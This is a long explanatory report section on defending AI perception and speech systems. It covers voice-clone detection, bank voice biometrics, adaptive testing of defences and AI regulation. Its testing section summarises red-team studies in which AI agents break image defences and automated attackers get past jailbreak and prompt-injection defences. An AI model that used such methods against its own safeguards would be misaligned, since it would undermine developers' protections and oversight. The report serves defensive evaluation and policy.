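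One reason is that a detector may learn the quirks of the generators in its training data rather than features common to all synthetic speech. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which detectors that were 99% accurate on ASVspoof data had equal error rates above 50%, worse than chance, on data from elsewhere. It also points out that even Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains no speech from three recent generators, Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS. Fraudulent phone calls often involve emotional speech and live-streamed audio, and the paper notes that few researchers have tested detectors on either.

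Tests from 2026 address part of this gap. In the ImageCLEF contest, some teams made fakes of 16 speakers and scored points for evading other teams' detectors, according to *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). The detector teams did not know in advance which generators they would face. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), 13 systems had passed 95% accuracy by late October on a leaderboard of commercial detectors run by the company Podonos. Commercial detection has improved since 2024, but a detector at 95% still gets one clip in 20 wrong.

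### Codecs and telephone lines

A codec compresses sound for transmission by discarding detail that listeners hardly miss, which can include the traces left by a voice generator. A traditional phone line also carries nothing above 4 kHz, half the range of the recordings used to train most detectors.

Compression can make genuine speech look fake too. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) describes a detector that was almost perfect on every ASVspoof 5 attack and made most of its errors on genuine codec-compressed clips, some of them heavily compressed. Training can reduce this problem. The 2026 detector with the 3.60% EER kept its error rate between 2.88% and 3.49% on ten codec settings, though it rose to 4.48% on the hardest, which includes real telephone and Bluetooth devices.

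Neural codecs such as EnCodec are harder to handle because many speech generators use the same networks to produce audio. A detector that learns to recognise the codec will catch those generators, but it will also flag a genuine caller whose phone app uses that codec. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) reports equal error rates (EERs) of about 20% even for detectors trained on such fakes. The EER rose by at least another 9.79 points when the genuine speech was also passed through neural codecs. The detectors did worse on codecs related to their training data than on an unfamiliar one, so more training on codec-based fakes can increase the risk of rejecting real people.

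### Why attempts need a limit

Suppose a system wrongly accepts 1% of clones. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), compared with 4.9% for five attempts. Limiting the attacker to five attempts therefore helps about as much as reducing the rate of wrongly accepted clones from 1% to 0.01%.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a system that rejects a clone once will probably reject it again. The attacker can reduce this dependence by changing the generator or the sample of the victim's voice.

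*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the US standards agency's current rules, limits attempts for the kinds of biometrics it permits. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system has a good spoofing detector, the system must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with such a detector, it must switch the biometric off. If a voice system accepts 1% of clones, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of getting in, and the required waits would add only 45 minutes. A bank that uses voice would need a much lower limit.

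A limit on each account is not enough either. An attacker who tries once on each of 500 accounts never reaches the limit, and on average gets into five of them. The bank also has to count failures by phone number, device and calling pattern.

### Who still accepts a voice

Under the same guidelines, which apply to US federal agencies, biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used." They allow other biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. Private banks do not have to follow them, and several large institutions still use voice.

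| Organisation | Position on voice identification |
|---|---|
| Lloyds Bank, UK | Still offered in November 2026, with a fixed phrase |
| HSBC, UK | Still offered in May 2026, with a fixed phrase |
| Australian Taxation Office | Still enrolling and verifying callers in January 2026 |
| Inland Revenue, New Zealand | Required for some self-service options |
| Schwab and Vanguard, US | Offered to clients |
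| Amazon Connect, a call-centre service | Support set to end on 20 May 2026 |
| US federal agencies | Barred by the 2025 guidelines |

The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) lets callers answer questions instead of enrolling a voiceprint. Inland Revenue also lets people delete their voiceprints, and Vanguard lists voice verification alongside one-time codes. The clearest withdrawal is by a supplier, Amazon. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant who blames Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, so the decision is weak evidence about whether voice verification is safe. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* is adding voice biometrics, with one-time passwords as an option.

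The banks' public claims are hard to defend. HSBC tells customers in *Telephone banking* that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice", and Schwab calls deepfakes "no match for sophisticated technology". Yet in 2023, reporters from The Wall Street Journal and Vice reportedly got past their own banks' voice checks with synthetic speech, and a US senator then questioned six financial companies, including Schwab (Biometric Update, *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*).

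HSBC (2021) said its voice check, which then had 2.8 million users, stopped £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. Voice checks stop the many fraudsters who have a stolen security number but no recording of the victim. This supports using voice in addition to the security number rather than in place of it. Banks are working on combined checks, such as voice plus a PIN or a security question, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

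### Proving where a call comes from

*The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) reports that voice fraud in banking rose by about 30% in 2025. Much of the damage comes from deceiving people, which a check on the bank's phone line cannot prevent. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to a caller who sounded like an acquaintance with a relative in hospital. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Fideuram lost €95 million to AI impersonation.

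Watermarking marks synthetic speech as a program generates it. In a simple scheme, the generator adds a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, scaled to about 1% of the speech's typical level. A detector that has the pattern multiplies each sound sample by the matching element and adds up the results. If the speech's typical level is 1, the watermark contributes 0.01 × n over n samples, while the speech itself contributes a random amount of around √n. At 16,000 samples per second, five seconds of sound has 80,000 samples, so the watermark contributes 800 and the speech about 283. After 20 seconds, the watermark contributes 3,200 and the speech about 566, so the detector can clearly distinguish the watermark from the speech.

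Watermarking helps a company recognise speech from its own generator. It does little against a fraudster, who can choose a generator that adds no watermark, and a phone codec may damage a watermark that is present. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a voice is real.

Call authentication verifies the connection rather than the voice. Singapore's OCBC calls customers inside its own app, where the customer has already logged in, so customers have reason to suspect an ordinary call from someone claiming to represent the bank. Since April 2026, people in Australia have been able to use the tax office's app to check whether a caller works there, according to Count's *New ATO Verify Call Feature Against Phone Scams*. HSBC customers can prove their own identity by approving a request in the bank's app during the call.

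Approving a request in an app is safer than reading a code aloud, because a fraudster can ask the customer for the code and pass it on. NIST does not count typed codes as resistant to phishing, and it restricts the use of codes sent over the phone network. App approval can still fail if a fraudster phones the bank and the customer at the same time and persuades the customer to tap "confirm", so the screen should state what the approval will allow.

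| Method | What it can establish | Does it depend on how good the clone is? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | That a particular generator made the speech | No | Fraudsters can use another generator |
| Call authentication | That the call comes from a known app or account | No | Both sides need the app, and people can approve a false request |
| Call-back | That the person at a known number made the request | No | Takes time, and fails if the attacker controls that number |

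Calling back needs no new technology. The person who receives an urgent request hangs up and dials a number they already had, never one the caller supplies. A company can require this for any large payment or change of bank details, and a power grid's control room can require it for any phoned instruction to switch equipment. The rule has to cover requests from the chief executive too, whose voice a fraudster is most likely to clone.

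## How should a defence be tested before it is relied on?

Defences against adversarial inputs have often looked strong in their designers' tests and then failed when other researchers attacked them. The designers had mostly tested with attacks made for undefended models. If a defence disrupts the calculation behind such an attack, for instance by adding random noise, the attack stops working. But changes to the input that fool the model still exist, and an attacker may find them another way.

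*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient calculation that attackers use. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

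Almost no designers used adaptive testing in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences to find out whether defences had improved as well. They defeated all 13, including a detector of altered speech recordings, and found that most added no protection at all.

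The designers had attacked their own defences, but many had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the designers' own and needed no new techniques. Tramèr's team chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for all defences of the time. But a buyer should not be reassured just because a designer reports an adaptive test.

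Patch defences for object detectors have a similar record. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, retested 11 of them and found that attackers who knew the defence could get past most of those that had no proof of robustness. One defence, PAD, held up well, which the researchers attribute to how hard it is to calculate an attack through its large, complex model. A similar difficulty misled designers in 2018, so a better attack may still defeat PAD. It also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a vehicle.

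### Automated attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each one must be designed for a particular defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents write attacks on published image defences. Together, the agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, so newer models would probably break more.

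Automated attackers have also exposed weak tests of language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues combined automated search with human attackers and got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their success rate was above 90% against most of these defences, though most designers had reported rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns only whether each attempt worked, yet still beats many defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

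In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an AI attacker succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios on its first attempt but in 8.3% to 19.0% when it had 15 rounds to adapt. *Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents can also improve attack methods, sometimes just by tuning the methods' settings.

These experiments used digital images and text, not lasers or loudspeakers in the field. Even so, their methods let developers attack a detector or a voice agent thousands of times with little effort, so there is little excuse for testing with only a fixed set of attacks. Google already runs adaptive attacks against its own model's defences, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains.

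### A test plan in six stages

A sensible plan starts with the cheapest tests, so that testers can reject a weak defence before paying for track tests. At each stage, they should record harm, false alarms, delay and the resources the attacker needs.

| Stage | Harm | False alarms | Delay | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | The effect that counts as a successful attack | The most the service can tolerate | The longest delay that still leaves time to stop | Assumed budget, skill, access and number of attempts |
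| 2. Attacks on the model | Worst result for any attack, as well as the average | Errors on clean inputs | Processing time on the system's own computer | Queries and computing time |
| 3. Attacks on the whole system | Collisions, missed stops or false commands carried out | Needless stops or refusals in runs without an attack | Time from the false signal to a safe response | Equipment, distance and preparation time |
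| 4. An attacker who knows the defence | Increase over stage 3 | Alarms the attacker can trigger on purpose | Delay the attacker can force | Extra time and money the defence imposes |
| 5. Bad weather or noise | Real objects or commands missed | Rate per hour in each condition | Slowest response in each condition | Whether a weaker attack now works |
| 6. Retesting after an update | Any result worse than before | Any increase | Any increase | Whether an old attack has become easier |

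Testers should fix the threat model and the pass mark before the first attack, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence against the attacker its own designers had specified, so the designers could not object that the threat model had changed.

In the second stage, testers can run thousands of attacks on stored images or recordings. For LiDAR, *ATLAS* (2026) provides a set of real drives with false points added or true ones removed, within limits based on what attackers' hardware can do. The testers also have to make sure that their attacks work properly. Athalye and colleagues list several signs that they do not:

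- Random changes find errors that calculated changes miss.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change, when it could simply replace the whole picture.

Testers need to report a defence's worst result as well as its average, because an attacker will choose whatever works best. One defence that Zheng and colleagues tested averaged 56.7 on a 100-point scale for finding people, but scored 6.4 in its worst case. Testers also need to measure how much a defence helps the detector find people, because the defence that located adversarial patches most accurately was not the one that helped the detector most.

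The third stage uses real sensors and the complete software. Stickers that often hid signs from research models mostly failed on commercial cars. Physical tests can also reveal new faults. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches from different distances and angles and in different light, the defence PAD did worse than many of its rivals because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture. For a voice assistant, testers play the attack through a loudspeaker in a furnished room.

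In the fourth stage, the attackers get the defence's design, code and alarm thresholds, and enough time to use them. One defence, which inspected a language model's attention, worked well only until attackers took it into account. The testers should decide in advance how much time and money to spend and report both, because finding no successful attack in six months is much stronger evidence than finding none in two days. They should also try to set off the defence's alarms, since an attacker may only want to stop the service.

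In the fifth stage, the testers run the system with no attacker, in rain, fog, low sun and darkness, or with traffic noise, a television and a poor phone line. They have to keep the defence switched on, because a filter that never removes a pedestrian in sunshine may do so in rain.

After every update, the testers rerun each attack that has ever worked. They also need to run new adaptive attacks, because a retrained model can have new weaknesses that the old attacks miss. A small software change may require repeating only the first two stages, but a new sensor or a new rule for combining sensors requires repeating the physical tests.

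### What the numbers can show

If an attack succeeds with probability p in each trial, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result just 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, the upper bound on its success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, the testers would probably have seen at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. At five minutes a run, that is 250 hours on a test track instead of 25.

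The trials have to be independent. If testers run each of ten patches 30 times on the same afternoon, and each patch either always works or never does, the 300 runs count as only ten trials. If none of the ten patches works, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 26%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled, and a deliberate attacker does not sample at random. Suppose that one in every 200 sticker patterns fools a detector every time. If the testers pick 300 patterns at random, there is a 22% chance that none of them works (0.995³⁰⁰), and they would then correctly report an attack success rate below 1%. But an attacker who buys the same detector and tries patterns on it will need about 200 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it on every vehicle with that detector.

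Random trials are good evidence of how a defence handles accidents and unskilled attackers. For skilled attackers, it is more useful to know how much effort a capable team spent before it broke the defence or gave up. Even if the team gave up, that does not prove the defence is secure, because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one way through and the defender must show that there is none.

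### Public programmes and tools

The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Its budget documents attributed the brittleness of existing defences partly to weak testing. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that the Pentagon's AI office received some of its tools.

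DARPA's *GARD* page lists four resources that remain open to other researchers. Armory is a testbed for repeatable trials, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a collection of photographs of physical patches, but Zheng and colleagues consider it too small for a thorough evaluation. The fourth is a set of practice defences from Google, and AI agents can now break 87% of them.

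DARPA's current programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which has no connection with the driving-model paper of the same name. It moves testing from the laboratory to field exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes plans for two nine-month exercises, the first with a driverless ground vehicle and the second with a drone. The red team's score is

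R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack that halves the vehicle's speed, with T and C both at 0.4, scores 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.2. If the team later achieves the same effect in half the time and at half the cost, the score rises to 2.9.

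Including the attacker's effort is better than measuring the success rate alone. But the ground exercise measures performance by average speed, which would be a poor choice for public transport. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian may not slow down at all, so the most dangerous attack could get a low score.

SABER also excludes language models, so it will produce little evidence about voice agents, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The programme is still under way. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests.

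NIST's Dioptra is software for running and recording tests of AI models so that another team can repeat them. NIST intends it for developers, buyers and outside auditors. It left its trial phase in July 2024, according to SC Media, and had reached version 1.1.0 by May 2026. It helps mainly with the second stage of the plan, since nobody can test a lens or a laser filter in software alone. NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a project by NIST's cybersecurity centre to build a public dataset and testbed with difficult and adversarial traffic conditions. A more general NIST guide to designing AI evaluations was open for public comment until October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

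### A safety argument for a driverless shuttle

Test results become useful when an operator links them to a specific safety claim. For example, a hypothetical shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital at up to 25 km/h. It has cameras, radar and LiDAR, and it slows down when they disagree. The operator claims that a person at the roadside with a laser cannot make the shuttle hit a pedestrian.

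The operator first has to work out what distance counts as "in time". Some passengers stand, so the shuttle brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It travels 3.5 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 8 metres while braking. It therefore has to detect a pedestrian at least 11.5 metres away, even when the laser has disabled the LiDAR.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
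| The cameras and radar detect a pedestrian in time without the LiDAR | The shuttle stopped for a dummy in all 300 runs with the LiDAR flooded | All runs took place in dry daylight, and nobody attacked the cameras |
| The shuttle slows down when its sensors disagree | It did so in every one of those runs, but a team that knew the alarm threshold avoided the alarm in 8 of 40 further runs | The shuttle stopped in those 8 runs only because the cameras found the dummy |
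| Needless stops are rare | Three in 1,000 hours of driving without an attack | The operator did all the driving in summer |

The first result puts the collision rate below about 1% per attack, for attacks like those in the test. The operator cannot turn this into a yearly risk because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack. The third result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 7.75 needless stops per 1,000 hours, or about one every nine days for a shuttle that runs 14 hours a day.

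The gaps matter more together than separately. The system has two apparent lines of defence, the disagreement alarm and the remaining sensors. In the eight runs where the attackers avoided the alarm, only the cameras prevented a collision, and they might also fail at night or if a second laser were aimed at them. The evidence therefore does not support the operator's claim as stated.

The evidence does support a more limited service. The operator could start in dry daylight at 15 km/h, with an attendant who can brake. At that speed the shuttle needs 5 metres to stop. Before extending the service, the operator would test attacks on the LiDAR and cameras together, in darkness and rain, and change the alarm so that the informed team can no longer avoid it. Replacing the camera software would invalidate the first two rows of evidence, so the operator would have to repeat those runs.

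The operator needs a separate claim about attacks meant to stop the shuttle. A laser that repeatedly triggers the alarm may injure nobody on board, but the stopped shuttle may still block the road to the hospital. The tests would have to measure how long the shuttle takes to clear the lane.

### Who should test

Developers should run all six stages themselves, because they know the system best and can fix faults early. But a critical service should not rely on their results alone. The 13 defences in the 2020 study came from capable researchers who had tried to break their own work, and outsiders still defeated every one. Designers also have a reason to stop testing when an attack fails, because they want their defence to work.

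An outside team needs a working copy of the system to test, and this is often hard to get. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on image defences that had public code, but could get the defences from only 46 to run. Outdated software and missing instructions were common reasons for the failures. A transport authority should therefore require a working test version, and a spare vehicle or sensor, in the purchase contract.

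The authority or regulator should choose the testers, even if the manufacturer pays for them, because a laboratory that depends on manufacturers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Using more than one team can also uncover more attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three AI attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

Public laboratories can test models on hidden data, which prevents developers from training their models on the test. NIST launched such a programme for volunteered models in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Tests on hidden data do not replace testing against an attacker who adapts.

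### Sharing results without helping attackers

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 defences before publishing and offered them code or examples to check the results. Every group but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked. The team then released its code publicly. Public release was reasonable for research software, where the main danger was that other researchers would build on a defence that did not work.

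A LiDAR used in thousands of vehicles is different because replacing it takes years. Researchers who find an attack on it should first give the manufacturer, the operators and the regulator everything they need to reproduce the attack. The researchers can then publish which products are affected, what harm the attack caused, how much effort it took and what users should do. They can leave out the pattern, the timing and the equipment settings until a fix is in place.

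Withholding details also prevents other researchers from checking the result, and a manufacturer may use the delay to avoid fixing the fault. A publication deadline limits these problems, and its length should depend on the part affected. A few months may be enough for a detector that the manufacturer can retrain and update remotely. For hardware, the finders could publish a warning and interim measures early and withhold the technical details for longer. An independent laboratory could confirm the result in the meantime.

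Secrecy also offers less protection as AI attackers improve. In an early version of their work, Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the published paper on how to break a defence did not significantly raise its success rate. The models they tested dated from early 2025 or before, and a more capable agent might need only a short description. Manufacturers should therefore assume that attackers will work out the missing details, and use the time before they do to fix the fault.

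Sharing test results is harder for military programmes. Bastian's plan for SABER classifies part of the work to keep enemies from learning about weaknesses in weapons. But a bus operator may use the same kind of camera or LiDAR and would need to know about its weaknesses too. If DARPA finds a weakness in a commercial sensor, it could warn the manufacturer without revealing which military vehicles carry it.

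## What do laws and standards require before critical use?

Anyone who wants to put an AI perception or speech system into critical use faces a mix of laws, technical standards and government advice. Standards are usually voluntary, but a regulator may accept them as evidence that a product complies with a law. Nearly all of these documents tell developers to assess risks and record how they addressed them, but hardly any specify how much resistance to attack is enough.

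### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws because it names adversarial examples. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of these systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. A separate paragraph covers unintended errors and faults, and suggests redundancy and fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness.

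Article 15 does not mention sensor spoofing or jamming. A flood of laser pulses can hide a pedestrian even if the model correctly processes the data it receives. The Act probably still covers such an attack, because Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities". The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written about the original proposal, explains that the duty applies to the whole AI system, not only to the model.

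Protection must be "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 does not require them to state an attack success rate. A transport authority comparing two systems could therefore learn how often each misreads a clean sign, but not how often each misreads an attacked one.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

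Even then, many systems on sale will be exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units with no extra obligations until it significantly changes the design. A perception system launched in November 2027 could therefore be installed at new sites for years without meeting Article 15. Experience with satellite navigation showed how hard it is to add protection after equipment is installed. The exemption also gives providers a reason to delay redesigns, including those that would improve security.

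### Which infrastructure systems are covered

The high-risk list includes safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Recital 55* describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway" because an AI system does not become high-risk just because a power company uses it.

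The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include software that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, and cameras and radar that guard an energy site. The examples also include live translation between a transport control centre and its drivers, so the category can cover speech systems. Another entry in the Act's list covers AI that evaluates emergency calls.

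A robot that patrols a heating plant is not high-risk in these examples, because it can detect a danger but cannot act on it. Most software that predicts maintenance needs is also not high-risk. A model that detects damaged parts in drone photographs of power lines would probably not be high-risk either, for the same reason as the robot, even if the utility no longer sends people to inspect the lines.

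Some of the distinctions are hard to apply. Software that detects anomalies in power-grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a product component can count as a safety component because of what happens when it fails, even if its only purpose is to save energy. They count missed detections and false alarms as failures and accept that outside influences can cause them, so errors caused by an attacker would seem to be included. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

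Providers of critical infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. Of the uses on the list, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. A critical infrastructure system may therefore enter service without an independent team having attacked it, although outsiders have repeatedly broken defences that the designers had tested themselves.

Cars and aircraft fall under separate product laws, and only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply to them directly. Article 15 can therefore apply to a camera that controls traffic lights but not to a driverless car. Machinery has had the same treatment since July 2026, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

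### The standard meant to supply the details

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282, to support Article 15. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

The May 2026 draft has clauses on adversarial testing, what testers should assume the attacker knows, when to retest, and acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria clause shares a page with four other headings, which leaves little room for numerical limits for different kinds of sensor. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility makes sense while defences are immature, but a lenient assessor could accept a weak justification.

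The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". Thousands of false LiDAR points would not fit that definition, though they would fit the draft's broader term, "model evasion". The draft also covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a LiDAR receiver accepting forged pulses is an ordinary hardware problem and leave it out of the assessment.

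The iTeh standards catalogue lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the final vote if the outcome of the consultation, called the enquiry, is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version, so the first may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

### UN rules for vehicles

The main international law on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It binds manufacturers that seek vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, which include the EU's members, the UK and Japan but not the US.

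A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its security management system. It then needs approval for each type of vehicle. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not consider every threat listed in Annex 5 or did not test its defences sufficiently.

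The annex covers false messages, such as false satellite navigation messages, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a page in an online archive of vehicle rules. It also mentions manipulating a sensor's data, such as using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. Aiming a laser at a LiDAR is similar. A sticker on a road sign fits less well, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components".

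Regulation 155 refers to minimum performance levels, but each national authority adopts its own. An authority must share its levels with the others in a secure database at least 14 days before it first uses them to approve a vehicle, and the others can comment.

The annex also shows how hard it is to write a particular defence into a rule. In January 2023, an expert from the engineering body SAE International objected to listing cryptographic authentication of satellite messages as an example before it was widely available in production, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The objection was reasonable, since Galileo's authentication service did not become operational until 2025. Governments adopted revised spoofing examples that June by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). In April 2026, the UK proposed further changes to the list (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2026).

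Separate rules cover driverless vehicles. Governments adopted the first international regulation for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) numbers it 185 and lists cars, buses and goods vehicles among those it covers. The manufacturer must run a safety management system and write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A parallel regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires monitoring after vehicles enter service.

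Regulation 185 is more likely to enter into force in early 2027 than within the month or so that UN News (2026) expected. The United Nations (2026) dated its formal notice to governments 30 July, and the underlying treaty gives them six months to object.

Under the new rules, a driverless vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This requirement is hard to apply to sensor attacks because the result depends on how performance is judged. Almost any successful LiDAR attack breaches the rule if the vehicle must avoid every collision that a person would have avoided, but rare attacks hardly affect the result if performance is averaged over all driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers normal, critical and failure situations, and an attack could count as either a critical or a failure situation.

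The drafters intended this flexibility. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation of this technology".

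### Safety standards and security standards

Manufacturers use voluntary engineering standards to support their case for approval. Safety standards mostly deal with faults, design weaknesses and rare events, while security standards deal with deliberate attacks. Suppose a pattern of reflections hides a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR once in 10 million kilometres. Safety assessors might accept that risk. But if an attacker learns to reproduce the pattern beside a crossing, the rate at which it occurs by chance is no longer a good measure of the risk.

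ISO 21448 (2022) covers safety in cases where nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts vehicle safety engineering to AI components and calls for evidence to support developers' safety claims. UL 4600, first published in the US in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover but sets no pass/fail criteria for the product's performance.

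ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the security standard for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to identify threats, estimate the harm and rate how feasible each attack is. An example scale in its annex adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means the attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means its feasibility is very low.

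For a team developing a LiDAR attack from scratch, an assessor might give:

- 17 points for up to six months of work
- 6 for expert skill
- 0 for inside knowledge, because the necessary information is public
- 4 for a moderate opportunity
- 4 for specialised equipment.

The total is 31, so the rating is "very low". If someone then publishes a working design, a skilled technician might copy it within a week. The score for time would drop to 1 and the score for expertise to 3, lowering the total to 12 and raising the rating to "high", even though the LiDAR hasn't changed. AI agents that help people reproduce attacks could have a similar effect. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, which is especially important for ratings like this one.

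An attack that uses a sticker or a roadside mirror can go unaddressed under both safety and security standards. The safety team may leave it out because the attack is deliberate, and the security team may leave it out because nobody touched the electronics. Buyers should therefore ask for a single list of hazards that both teams have reviewed.

### Advice for infrastructure operators

Operators of power stations and waterworks have more advice than binding rules on AI. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles include no test that a system must pass. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI at all, keep people responsible for decisions and plan for failure, and they warn against letting language models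 make safety decisions. Planning for failure is useful against sensor attacks because a safe fallback can help even when nobody foresaw the attack.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It lists adversarial examples among common security concerns and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. NIST has been preparing a version for critical infrastructure.

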